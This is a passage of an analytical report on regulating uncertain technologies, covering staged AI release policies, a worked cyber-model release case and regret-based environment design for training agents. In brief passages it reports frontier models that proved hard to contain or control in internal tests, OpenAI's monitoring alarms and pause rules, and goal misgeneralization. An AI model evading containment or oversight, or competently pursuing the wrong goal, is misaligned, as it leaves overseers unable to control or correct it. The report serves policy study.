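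They warn of "weak optimism", in which the developer keeps going because no disaster has occurred, although the regulator would stop on the same evidence. In their example, a release has four stages, each worth +12 if the system is beneficial. If it is harmful, the stages cost society 8, 16, 24 and 32, and the developer bears half of each loss. Both sides begin with p at 0.45.

| Stage | Loss to society if harmful | p the developer needs to go ahead | p the regulator would need | Developer's p if no warning has come |
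|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25% | 40% | 45% |
| 2 | 16 | 40% | 57% | 45% |
| 3 | 24 | 50% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 32 | 57% | 73% | 58% |

From the second stage onwards, the developer is always just confident enough to continue, but less confident than the regulator would require. The developer's reasoning is sound, because the absence of a warning is evidence of safety. But a harmful system gets to the last stage without a warning 59% of the time, and the expected result for society is about −12. A developer that learned nothing would have stopped after the second stage, for an expected result of −2.4. Koh and Sanguanmoo write in a November 2025 version of the paper that "a little learning is dangerous". They cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's argument that releasing AI gradually and learning from experience is the best way to make it safe, and respond that learning alone is no reassurance.

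In the 2024 version, a fixed fee combined with a hard quota gives the best guarantee. In the example, the quota is the first stage, and the fee is 3.2, which is what the developer would expect to earn from that stage if it learned nothing. A developer that may learn something useful expects to earn at least as much, so it still takes part. Unlike a tax on each stage, the fee is the same wherever the developer stops, so it does not distort the decision about where to stop.

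The guarantee follows from two cases. If the developer stops before the quota, it has seen evidence bad enough to deter someone who bears only half the harm, so the regulator would have wanted to stop too. If the developer reaches the quota, the first stage runs in full. The developer's private learning can therefore only improve on what the regulator expected from the first stage at the outset, so society's expected result is at least +1.

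The 2024 version counts the fee as a gain for the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo dropped this assumption in 2025 because a government could return the money, and the best policy became a quota with no tax below it. This quota gives the same guarantee when the regulator does not know how much of the harm the developer bears. They also explain that liability after the event is a poor substitute because a court can tell whether a technology was harmful only if developers have scaled it up enough to reveal the harm, which is what the regulator is trying to prevent.

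The quota can change only in response to the regulator's own evidence. A developer whose excellent private evidence makes it 90% confident faces the same limit as one that is 58% confident, because the regulator cannot tell them apart. When the system is beneficial, the limit reduces its benefits, which gives regulators a reason to build their own expertise. In practice, a developer could also share its evidence in a form the regulator can check.

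*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the theory to developers that learn both from scaling up and from waiting. The regulator then gets the best guarantee by capping how far the technology may go by each date and revising the cap as its own evidence changes. A developer that goes more slowly than the cap allows is waiting to see whether bad news arrives, and the regulator benefits from that wait. The result also holds if waiting gives people time to make a harmful technology safe. Of the policies with the best guarantee, this cap is the only one the regulator will want to keep to whatever happens, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

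Real sandboxes offer little evidence for or against these theories. More than 50 regulators have adopted them since the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one for financial firms in 2015, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) finds little empirical evidence that they are good policy. The firms that take part seem to benefit, but nobody has shown that their innovations help anyone else. The sandboxes Allen assesses relax the rules for participants and give them guidance, whereas those in these models restrict what a developer could otherwise do.

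### Which conclusions survive without a prior

| Model | Who learns | From what | Can people undo a release? | Probabilities assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Everyone equally | Time passing | In some sectors | A shared prior and a known rate of disaster |
| Gans | A single planner | Use, or laboratory tests | Both cases considered | A single prior |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Developer and regulator, from the same results | A limited trial | Yes, with irreversible release as a special case | The regulator's prior, with developers more optimistic |
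| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The developer, and perhaps the regulator to a lesser extent | Scaling up, and in 2026 also time | No | A shared prior on benefit, but none on what the developer will learn |

Even the last of these models removes only some of the probabilities, because the regulator's prior still determines the quota. In the four-stage example, the regulator would allow no release if p were 0.2 and three stages if p were 0.7.

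The timing of adoption depends just as heavily on the prior. In Acemoglu and Lensman's slower-growth example, every sector uses the technology after about 24 years if the starting probability of disaster is 5%, after 43 years if it is 20%, and after 64 years if it is 50%. But sectors adopt in the same order at every prior. People who disagree about the probability of disaster can still agree to start with the sectors where a mistake would do the least damage, if they agree on which sectors those are.

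Being able to stop also remains valuable. In Gans's two-period version of the running example, a planner who releases in full gets +120 or −40 if they can stop, and +120 or −80 if they cannot, so having the option is never worse and sometimes better. Whether to release at all still depends on the prior, because releasing with the option to stop has an expected value of −8 at p = 0.2 and +72 at p = 0.7. Without a prior, the planner must use another rule. The largest regret is 120 for withholding and 40 for releasing with the option to stop, so the planner would release under minimax regret but still withhold under maximin.

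The best size for a trial depends on the prior, p. Under the assumptions used above, it is 9% of the population at p = 0.2 and 81% at p = 0.3, and from 0.4 upwards the regulator would release to everybody at once. Two advisers with different priors could still agree in advance to expand the system if the trial shows it is beneficial and to withdraw it if the trial shows it is harmful. Agreeing on what would count as showing either is harder, because ambiguous results may still leave them on different sides of 0.4.

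A quota can be justified without a prior, though the limit may fall at a different stage than it would with one. In the four-stage example, suppose the developer proceeds to the regulator's limit. A two-stage limit minimizes the maximum regret. If the system is beneficial, society misses two further stages worth 24, and if it is harmful, society loses 8 + 16 = 24. Without a limit, society could lose 80 from a harmful system. As with release to part of the population, this protection disappears if the first step can trigger the whole loss.

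## The three methods applied to a staged AI release

AI companies and governments already release many systems in stages. Most of their schemes specify something to watch, a point at which the rules change, and a way to pull back. Minimax regret, robustness testing and pathways can each add something to such a scheme, and a model with strong cyber abilities is a good test case.

### How staged release works in 2026

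The leading AI companies tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, lists four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research. None concerns cyberattacks. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report in which it must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

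Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. It will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This commitment holds until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay as needed to match its competitors' safeguards, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk.

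Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI first used the Critical rating in 2026, for its model Astra. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, which means the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking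 cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released Astra by September 4.

The August 18 post also sets an unusually precise trigger for pausing. OpenAI monitors its most capable models during training and tests, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. After the most serious alarms, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether the alarm is real. But the rule covers activity inside the company, which staff can see and switch off, whereas misuse by customers is harder to see.

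Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses critical capability levels. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, before the company deploys a model broadly, an internal body must approve a safety case, which is a documented argument that the model is safe enough. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the April 2026 update an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

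Companies often give vetted users access that the public does not get. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) describes a 2026 US executive order under which developers may voluntarily let federal agencies examine a sufficiently capable model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The benchmarking process that sets the capability threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed it.

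The European Union's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under a public authority's supervision before putting them on the market. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, explain that Article 57 requires every member state to set up at least one by August 2, 2026. Entry is voluntary. Companies can test in real-world conditions but remain liable for any damage, and they leave with a report they can use as evidence in later audits. The authority can suspend a test if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce.

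A pilot in Utah has more explicit stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the pilot, which began on October 5 and lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

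These numbers are large enough to reveal common errors. If 1% of the system's prescriptions were wrong, there would be a 37% chance of no error among the first 100 patients but less than a 1% chance of none among the first 500. Later errors could take longer to find. At the same error rate, physicians who checked 20 prescriptions a week would need five weeks on average to find one. The pilot loosens oversight after a certain number of patients. A complete plan would also specify an error rate at which the pilot returns to the previous stage.

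*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes changing the degree of oversight continuously instead. An organisation would blend the AI's recommendation with one from a process it has already validated, and shift the weights as evidence arrives. Unlike a count of patients, this method requires probabilities. In simulations, it worked best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule of returning immediately to the validated process did better.

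| Scheme | Signpost | Trigger | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evidence on four capabilities, and competitors' progress | Anthropic judges that a model has crossed a threshold | Delay or pause |
| OpenAI | Capability tests and monitoring alarms | A High or Critical rating, or an alarm that staff cannot dismiss | Hold back release, or pause training |
| Google DeepMind | Capability tests | A critical capability level | Refuse to approve the safety case |
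| Vetted access | Users' requests | A breach of the usage rules | Close the account |
| EU sandbox | Results of supervised tests | A significant risk without an effective remedy | Suspend the test |
| Utah pilot | Physicians' reviews | The 100th and 500th patients | Return to approval in advance |

The companies set their thresholds mostly by what a model can do. That is a sensible basis for deciding how strong the safeguards should be, but not for judging whether release would help or harm.

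### A model with strong cyber abilities

Suppose a developer has a model of this kind and four options. It can withhold the model, offer it only to vetted defenders such as software maintainers, give the public hosted access, or publish the weights. The states are that defence gains most from the model, that attack gains most, or that a rival releases an equal model anyway. The payoffs below are invented, and measure each outcome against a world in which nobody releases such a model:

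| Option | Defence gains most | Attack gains most | Rival releases anyway | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 | 70 |
| Vetted defenders | +35 | −5 | +10 | **−5** | **35** |
| Public access | +60 | −40 | +5 | −40 | 40 |
| Open weights | +70 | −90 | 0 | −90 | 90 |

Vetted access loses some of the benefit because many small organisations would not get the model, and it does a little harm because some vetted users will misuse it or lose control of their accounts. If a rival launches a similar model, attackers will have such a tool whatever the developer does, so helping defenders is worth more than withholding the model.

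The best payoffs available in the three states are 70, 0 and 10. Vetted access falls short of them by 35, 5 and 0, and public access falls short by 10, 40 and 5. A developer using minimax regret therefore chooses vetted access, and so does one using maximin.

Maximin and minimax regret both select vetted access, but for different reasons. Without the rival state, withholding would never be worth less than 0, and maximin would select it. Minimax regret would still select vetted access. A developer who follows maximin therefore releases the model only because a rival might release one.

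Now suppose vetting excludes so many small hospitals and utilities that vetted access is worth only +20 when defence gains most. The largest regret for vetted access rises to 50, so minimax regret selects public access. Maximin still selects vetted access because the worst payoff for vetted access remains −5.

The minimax regret choice changes when this payoff falls below 30, only 5 less than the original estimate. That threshold depends on the open-weights option, even though neither rule selects it. If the developer took open weights off the list, the best payoff when defence gains most would be 60, and the threshold would fall to 20. At a payoff of 25, for example, the developer would choose public access if open weights were on the list and vetted access if they were not. The developer would have to decide whether open weights are a serious option before relying on the result.

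The advisers who put the probability of benefit at 0.7 and 0.2 would still disagree here. If they rule out a rival's release and "benefit" means that defence gains most, the optimists expect +30 from public access and +23 from vetted access. The pessimists expect −20 and +3. Vetted access is the better compromise, because the optimists would give up 7 by accepting it, while the pessimists would give up 23 by accepting public access. Releasing to a random share of the public would be a poor substitute, since the harm from cyberattacks is unlikely to be proportional to how many people have access.

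### The same case as a robustness test

The real situation may lie somewhere between the three states, and the −5 for vetted access depends on how well the vetting works. A small model can test both. Let *a* measure how far attackers gain rather than defenders, and *r* how far a rival's model takes the place of the developer's, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An option's payoff is then

(1 − r) × [(1 − a) × defence payoff + a × attack payoff] + r × rival payoff

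A third input is the share of vetted access that leaks to criminals. When attack gains most, vetted access is worth −5 if none of it leaks, as before, and −40 if all of it leaks, the same as public access. Trying 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for each input gives 125 futures, 25 for each level of leakage. An option counts as good enough if it is worth at least 0.

| Share of vetted access that leaks | Futures in which vetted access is good enough |
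|---|---|
| 0% | 23 of 25 |
| 25% | 21 of 25 |
| 50% | 20 of 25 |
| 75% | 18 of 25 |
| 100% | 17 of 25 |

Leakage does not affect the other options. Public access is good enough in 18 of the 25 futures, open weights in 13 and withholding in 5. Vetted access is therefore more robust than public access as long as leakage stays below three quarters. Above that, vetted access brings most of the harm of public access but not much more than half of the benefit.

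Vetted access fails in 26 of the 125 futures. Scenario discovery would point to the futures in which attackers gain most of the advantage (*a* is at least 0.75) and no rival has already given them an equal tool (*r* is at most 0.5). These conditions hold in 30 futures, including 23 of the 26 failures.

A developer can use this result to improve the policy. If stricter checks kept leakage at or below 25%, vetted access would fail in 12% of the remaining futures, compared with 21% of the original set. It would still fail in some futures even with no leakage, so the developer would also need to watch for signs that attackers were gaining.

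### The same case as a pathway map

On a pathway map, the developer could start with vetted defenders, move on to public access if the results are good, and withdraw the model if they are bad. Open weights are the end of the line. An illustrative plan might include these triggers:

| Current stage | Signpost | Go further if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | A rival's launch, and tests of the vetting process | A rival launches, or auditors' fake applications fail reliably | – |
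| Vetted defenders | Repairs, leaked access, and break-ins at a random sample of organisations | Maintainers repair 80% of reported flaws within 30 days and break-ins do not rise | More than 25% of fake applications succeed, or break-ins rise by 10% |
| Public access | The same sample of organisations, and misuse reports | – | Break-ins rise by 10% |
| Open weights | None that could change the decision | – | Impossible |

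A rival's launch should trigger the move from the first stage, withholding, to vetted access, because withholding would then be worth −20 and vetted access +10. The launch alone doesn't justify moving on to public access, which would be worth only +5.

Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year, the developer learns the true state after six months, and open weights are excluded from the options. The developer starts by giving access to vetted defenders. After six months, it switches to public access if defence gains most, withdraws the model if attack gains most, and keeps vetted access if a rival has launched. The payoffs are +47.5, −2.5 and +10 respectively. The largest regret is 12.5, half that of keeping vetted access all year.

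Starting with public access and adjusting after six months would be worth +60, −20 or +7.5, and its largest regret would be 20. Public access would be the better start only if less than 31% of the harm had occurred by the time the developer withdrew access. Attackers can use new flaws within days, so the signal would have to arrive very quickly to pass the timing test.

The calculation assumes that the first stage reveals the true state, which is optimistic. Vetted defenders can show how fast organisations repair flaws, but their behaviour is poor evidence of what criminals would do with public access. To learn about criminal use, the developer could hire specialists to imitate attackers, or study what happens after a rival's launch.

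### What each method needs and how it goes wrong

| Method | Inputs | Form of answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | A list of options and states, with a payoff for each combination | One option, or a share of the population | A small change in a payoff, or an option that nobody chooses, reverses the result |
| Robust decision making | A model, ranges for the unknowns and a standard of good enough | The conditions in which each policy fails | The model leaves out something important, or people treat the share of successful runs as a probability |
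| Adaptive pathways | A first step, signposts, triggers and the means to reverse | A sequence of actions with conditions for moving between them | The signal comes too late, or nobody acts on it |

All three methods favour starting with vetted defenders, but they don't confirm one another independently, because they all use the same invented payoffs. If vetted access is worth only +20 when defence gains most, the methods disagree. With open weights among the options, minimax regret then favours public access. Vetted access remains slightly more robust, since it is good enough in 93 of the 125 futures and public access in 90. The two pathways, one starting with vetted defenders and the other with public access, tie with a largest regret of 20 each.

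The methods are also useful for different tasks. The table of regrets shows which payoff is worth estimating more carefully, in this case the benefit that vetting forgoes. The robustness test shows that leakage is important, which could not be seen from the single −5 in the original table. A pathway adds a commitment about what to do next, but a developer who cannot observe leakage or break-ins would have no sound basis for the pathway's triggers.

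### How the assumptions compare with the record

Thieves can take weights that a developer has chosen not to publish. Anthropic's policy covers the theft of weights as well as misuse of its products. In May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand, because it judged that the few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risks then at issue. A developer whose stolen model could do harm worth −90 might judge differently. If thieves could take the weights whichever option the developer chose, every option might have a worst payoff of −90, and maximin would then rank them equally.

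Test results may also come after the decision they should inform. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* on December 1, 2026, three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Both models had taken over a simulated company network without help in every completed run. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

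The institute's results support OpenAI's Critical rating, and many criminals could afford the median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But the institute ran the tests with safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results are good evidence of what the models can do to an undefended network. They do not show whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a release, because nobody used the models to defend.

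Companies' own reporting can be slow too. Anthropic's regular risk reports may be up to 30 days out of date when published and come at least three months apart, so harm that takes eight weeks to become irreversible could start and reach that point between two reports. Anthropic can act without waiting for a report, and it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. But outsiders who rely on the regular reports may learn of a problem too late to press for a change.

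Rivals affect real policies as well as payoffs. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's 2025 update allows it to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic's two commitments to delay apply only when it has a clear lead or when all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safeguards, so neither applies if a careless rival is about to release such a model. These conditions are reasonable for each company on its own, but together they may make the rival state more likely, because each company has a reason to release if it expects others to.

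Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Yet in November it slowed down alone. It paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to be very damaging, although customers may yet move to competitors.

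In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for laws that would bind every developer, including risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators embedded in companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A speed limit would resemble the quota that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend for developers with private evidence. Amodei also objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the risk through training and safeguards. The payoff table can account for this by listing a release with better safeguards as a separate option. Better safeguards would not remove the uncertainty about how attackers and rivals respond.

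Withholding may be less safe than its payoff of 0 implies. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

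Given Anthropic's point, "withhold" seems to cover two options: keeping the model for internal use and stopping work on it. Suppose internal use causes an extra loss of 10 when attack gains most, whether or not the developer also releases the model. In that state, the original four options are then worth −10, −15, −50 and −100, while stopping work is worth 0. The largest regret of public access rises from 40 to 50, while that of vetted access stays at 35. Counting the danger of internal use therefore strengthens the case for vetted access over public access, even though the danger is the same under both.

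### When developers set their own triggers

Companies can also change the thresholds that are meant to restrain them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that approach with plans for itself, which it expects to meet regardless of what others do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. It then revised its threshold for automated research in April and July, and one of its weapons thresholds in May. Eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI announced that it would change its own framework.

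A company that revises its plan is not always evading it, because a good adaptive plan changes as people learn. OpenAI's new monitoring was stricter than the old and used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Anthropic's July revision resolved a real ambiguity by deciding that the threshold is not crossed when AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant.

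When a company changes a trigger, it is useful to check whether the old version would have stopped a release that the new one allows. Outsiders can do this only if the company keeps a record of both versions and publishes the relevant evidence. Anthropic publishes changes to its rules, and its board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. This makes it harder to change a rule unnoticed, but the same company still writes the rule, judges whether a model has crossed the threshold and earns the revenue from a release.

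Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes a different criticism. The companies' triggers are clear, but they are internal to each company and treat each hazard separately. For example, a cyberattack might disable safety systems in a biology laboratory, and no company's policy specifies who should then do what. Cloud providers, hospitals and governments would have to work this out during the crisis, without knowing how the others planned to respond.

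Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a set of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and run exercises. Access to the plans could be restricted where publication would help attackers.

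The proposal suits deep uncertainty because the parties don't need to agree on probabilities. An AI company may expect attackers to gain most while a hospital expects defenders to, but they can still tell each other what they would do if break-ins rose by 10%. In the cyber case, the hospital's plan might be the most valuable one. If it shows that the hospital needs 60 days to install an urgent repair, the developer learns something about a release's likely effect that no test of the model could reveal.

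Organisations have reasons to keep their plans vague, because a precise trigger limits what they can do later and gives competitors information. Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. Organisations might also deposit a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond would have to be large enough to outweigh the loss from acting. If a developer expected to lose 25 by moving from public back to vetted access, a bond of 10 would not change its decision. Somebody other than the developer would also have to decide whether the trigger had been met.

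Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they could not or would not carry out, that the scenarios might miss the crisis that occurs, and that companies or officials might influence the choice of scenarios for their own ends. He argues that setting up an imperfect registry now would be better than waiting for a perfect one. That seems right for the exercises, which are cheap and would expose some empty promises. His argument is less clearly right for lighter regulation, because a company could earn it with an impressive plan years before anybody found out whether the plan worked.

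## Training agents by minimax regret: environment design in reinforcement learning

A developer can apply minimax regret by hand when there are four options and three states. Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have used the same rule to train agents. The options are the ways an agent might behave, and the states are the environments it might face. There are too many to list, so a program has to search for the environments in which the agent's regret is highest. Most of the experiments use simulated mazes and robots, where researchers can measure how well the rule works.

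In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In this field, a policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed so far. The agent's return is the total reward from one attempt, usually with later rewards given less weight. A level is one fully specified training environment, such as a maze with a fixed layout.

An engineer who trains a robot to pick objects from a warehouse bin may not know how the objects will lie, but can still write a simulator that leaves their positions open. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) call such a simulator an underspecified environment in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Setting its free parameters produces a level, and environment design automates that step.

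### Three ways to choose levels

The simplest method is to pick levels at random. An agent that learns to maximise its average return over them follows equal weighting. Another method adds an adversary, a program that picks the levels where the agent's return is lowest, so the agent follows maximin. Dennis and colleagues proposed picking the levels where the agent's regret is highest, which leads to minimax regret.

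In their mazes, an agent that reaches the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), and one that never reaches it earns 0. Suppose the limit is 100 steps and a half-trained agent faces three levels:

| Level | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, goal 10 steps away | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Winding corridor, goal 50 steps away | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

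An adversary that minimizes the agent's return could pick either the corridor or the walled-in goal. Once the agent can solve the corridor, only unreachable goals still give it a return of 0, so the adversary picks those. Every policy earns the same return there, so the agent learns nothing. Anderson and Zachary pointed out that unavoidable disasters distort maximin in the same way.

An adversary that maximizes regret picks the corridor over an unsolvable level, because the unsolvable level has a regret of 0. Walls placed at random seldom form a corridor, and random levels do not get harder as the agent improves.

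Other decision rules also have counterparts in training. For example, if a policy is trained on the level where it does best with probability α and the level where it does worst otherwise, its average return equals its score under Hurwicz's rule. Dennis and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, almost any sensible ranking corresponds to some way of choosing levels. The main requirement is that the ranking never favours a policy whose best result is below another's worst.

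### PAIRED

To calculate regret exactly, the adversary would need to know the best possible return on every level. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three neural networks: the protagonist, which is the agent they want to improve, the antagonist, and the adversary that designs the levels. One round of training works like this:

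1. The adversary places the agent's starting point, the goal and up to 50 walls on a grid of 13 by 13 squares.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to raise this figure, and the protagonist to lower it.

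The adversary gets no reward for an unsolvable maze, because both agents fail. It gets the most reward for the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. With the 100-step limit, a corridor that takes 20 steps gives a regret of 0.82, compared with 0.55 for one that takes 50. When the protagonist learns to solve the short corridor, the adversary has to build a longer one, so the levels get harder roughly as fast as the protagonist improves.

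The argument that this process leads to minimax regret comes from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the antagonist and the adversary also coordinate on their best joint response to the protagonist, they act as a single player whose gain equals the protagonist's loss. The protagonist's equilibrium policy is then the one whose largest regret is smallest.

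Without that coordination, an equilibrium ensures only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. Training may also never reach an equilibrium.

### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret finds a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that success and failure are far enough apart. Let successful returns lie between S_min and S_max, and failed returns between F_min and F_max. The gap between them, C = S_min − F_max, must be wider than either range. The proof takes three steps:

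1. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has a regret below C on every level. If the level is solvable, both this policy and the best one succeed, so their returns differ by less than C. If it is unsolvable, both fail, and the same holds.
2. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there.
3. Minimax regret therefore never selects a policy that fails on a solvable level.

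Neither of the other rules has this property. Suppose one policy returns 0 on both of two levels, and another returns 100 on the first level and −1 on the second, which no policy can solve. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst return is 0 rather than −1, even though it fails on both levels.

Suppose there are five levels and any return of 75 or more is a success. One policy returns 75 on every level. Each of five other policies returns 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. Equal weighting selects one of these five because they average 80, even though each fails on one level. Minimax regret selects the first policy because its largest regret is 25, while each of the others has a largest regret of 100.

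The maze reward does not meet the theorem's condition. Successful returns run from 0.1 to almost 1 and failure earns 0, so the gap between failure and the lowest success is 0.1, while the successes span about 0.9. An agent that always reaches the goal, but only on the last permitted step, has a largest regret of 0.81. An agent that solves the open room perfectly but fails in the corridor has a largest regret of only 0.55, so minimax regret selects it over the slow agent. To get the guarantee, a designer has to make success worth much more than speed.

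### How well PAIRED agents transfer

Dennis and colleagues tested trained agents on human-designed mazes they had never seen. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained on the lowest-return levels solved the labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved the harder maze, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. Each percentage is a rough estimate, based on ten trials for each of five training runs.

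They also trained a simulated one-legged robot while an adversary pushed its joints. Once they lifted the limits on how hard the adversary could push, the maximin adversary made the task impossible and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable.

PAIRED is sensitive to how the adversary builds a level. When the adversary filled the grid square by square instead of choosing where to put each object, the mazes that agents solved had an average path length of about 2 steps instead of about 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary that fills the grid this way produces mostly impossible mazes. Both agents then fail, so the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no information about how to improve.

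Training on random levels has also worked much better in later experiments. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained on random levels solved a labyrinth in 51% of trials, and that PAIRED did about as well as random training on a set of eight mazes. PAIRED's large advantage in 2020 therefore seems to have depended partly on the training set-up.

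### Replaying and editing levels

A program can also generate random levels and keep those with high regret. *Prioritized level replay* does this with a store of, say, 4,000 levels. In each round, the program either generates new levels and estimates the agent's regret on them, or trains the agent on levels from the store. A new level replaces a stored one if its estimated regret is higher.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains how the program picks levels from the store. The program favors levels with higher estimated regret. It also favors levels whose estimates are old, because the agent has changed since the program made those estimates.

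The original version also trained the agent on newly generated levels, not just those with the highest regret, so the equilibrium argument did not apply. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) restores the guarantee with a version called robust replay, which uses new levels only for evaluation. Robust replay discards some of the agent's experience, and its guarantee still depends on reaching an equilibrium.

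Replay can only select from levels that the random generator produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small random changes to levels the agent has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the goal. It estimates the regret of each altered level and keeps those with high estimates. Many small edits can turn an almost empty room into a complicated maze that a random generator would hardly ever produce.

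According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), the idea comes from POET, an earlier method that evolves levels alongside a population of specialist agents. ACCEL instead trains one general agent and can run on a single desktop graphics card. At equilibrium, that agent also follows minimax regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests robust replay and ACCEL as remedies for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

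### Estimating regret without knowing the best return

Replay and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they need another estimate of the best possible return. Most versions use the agent's value function, its running forecast of the return it will get from its current position. There are two common estimates:

- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the best return the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the forecast, averaged over every step of an attempt.
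- Positive value loss (PVL) measures, at each step, how far later events turned out better than the forecast. It counts disappointments as zero and averages the result.

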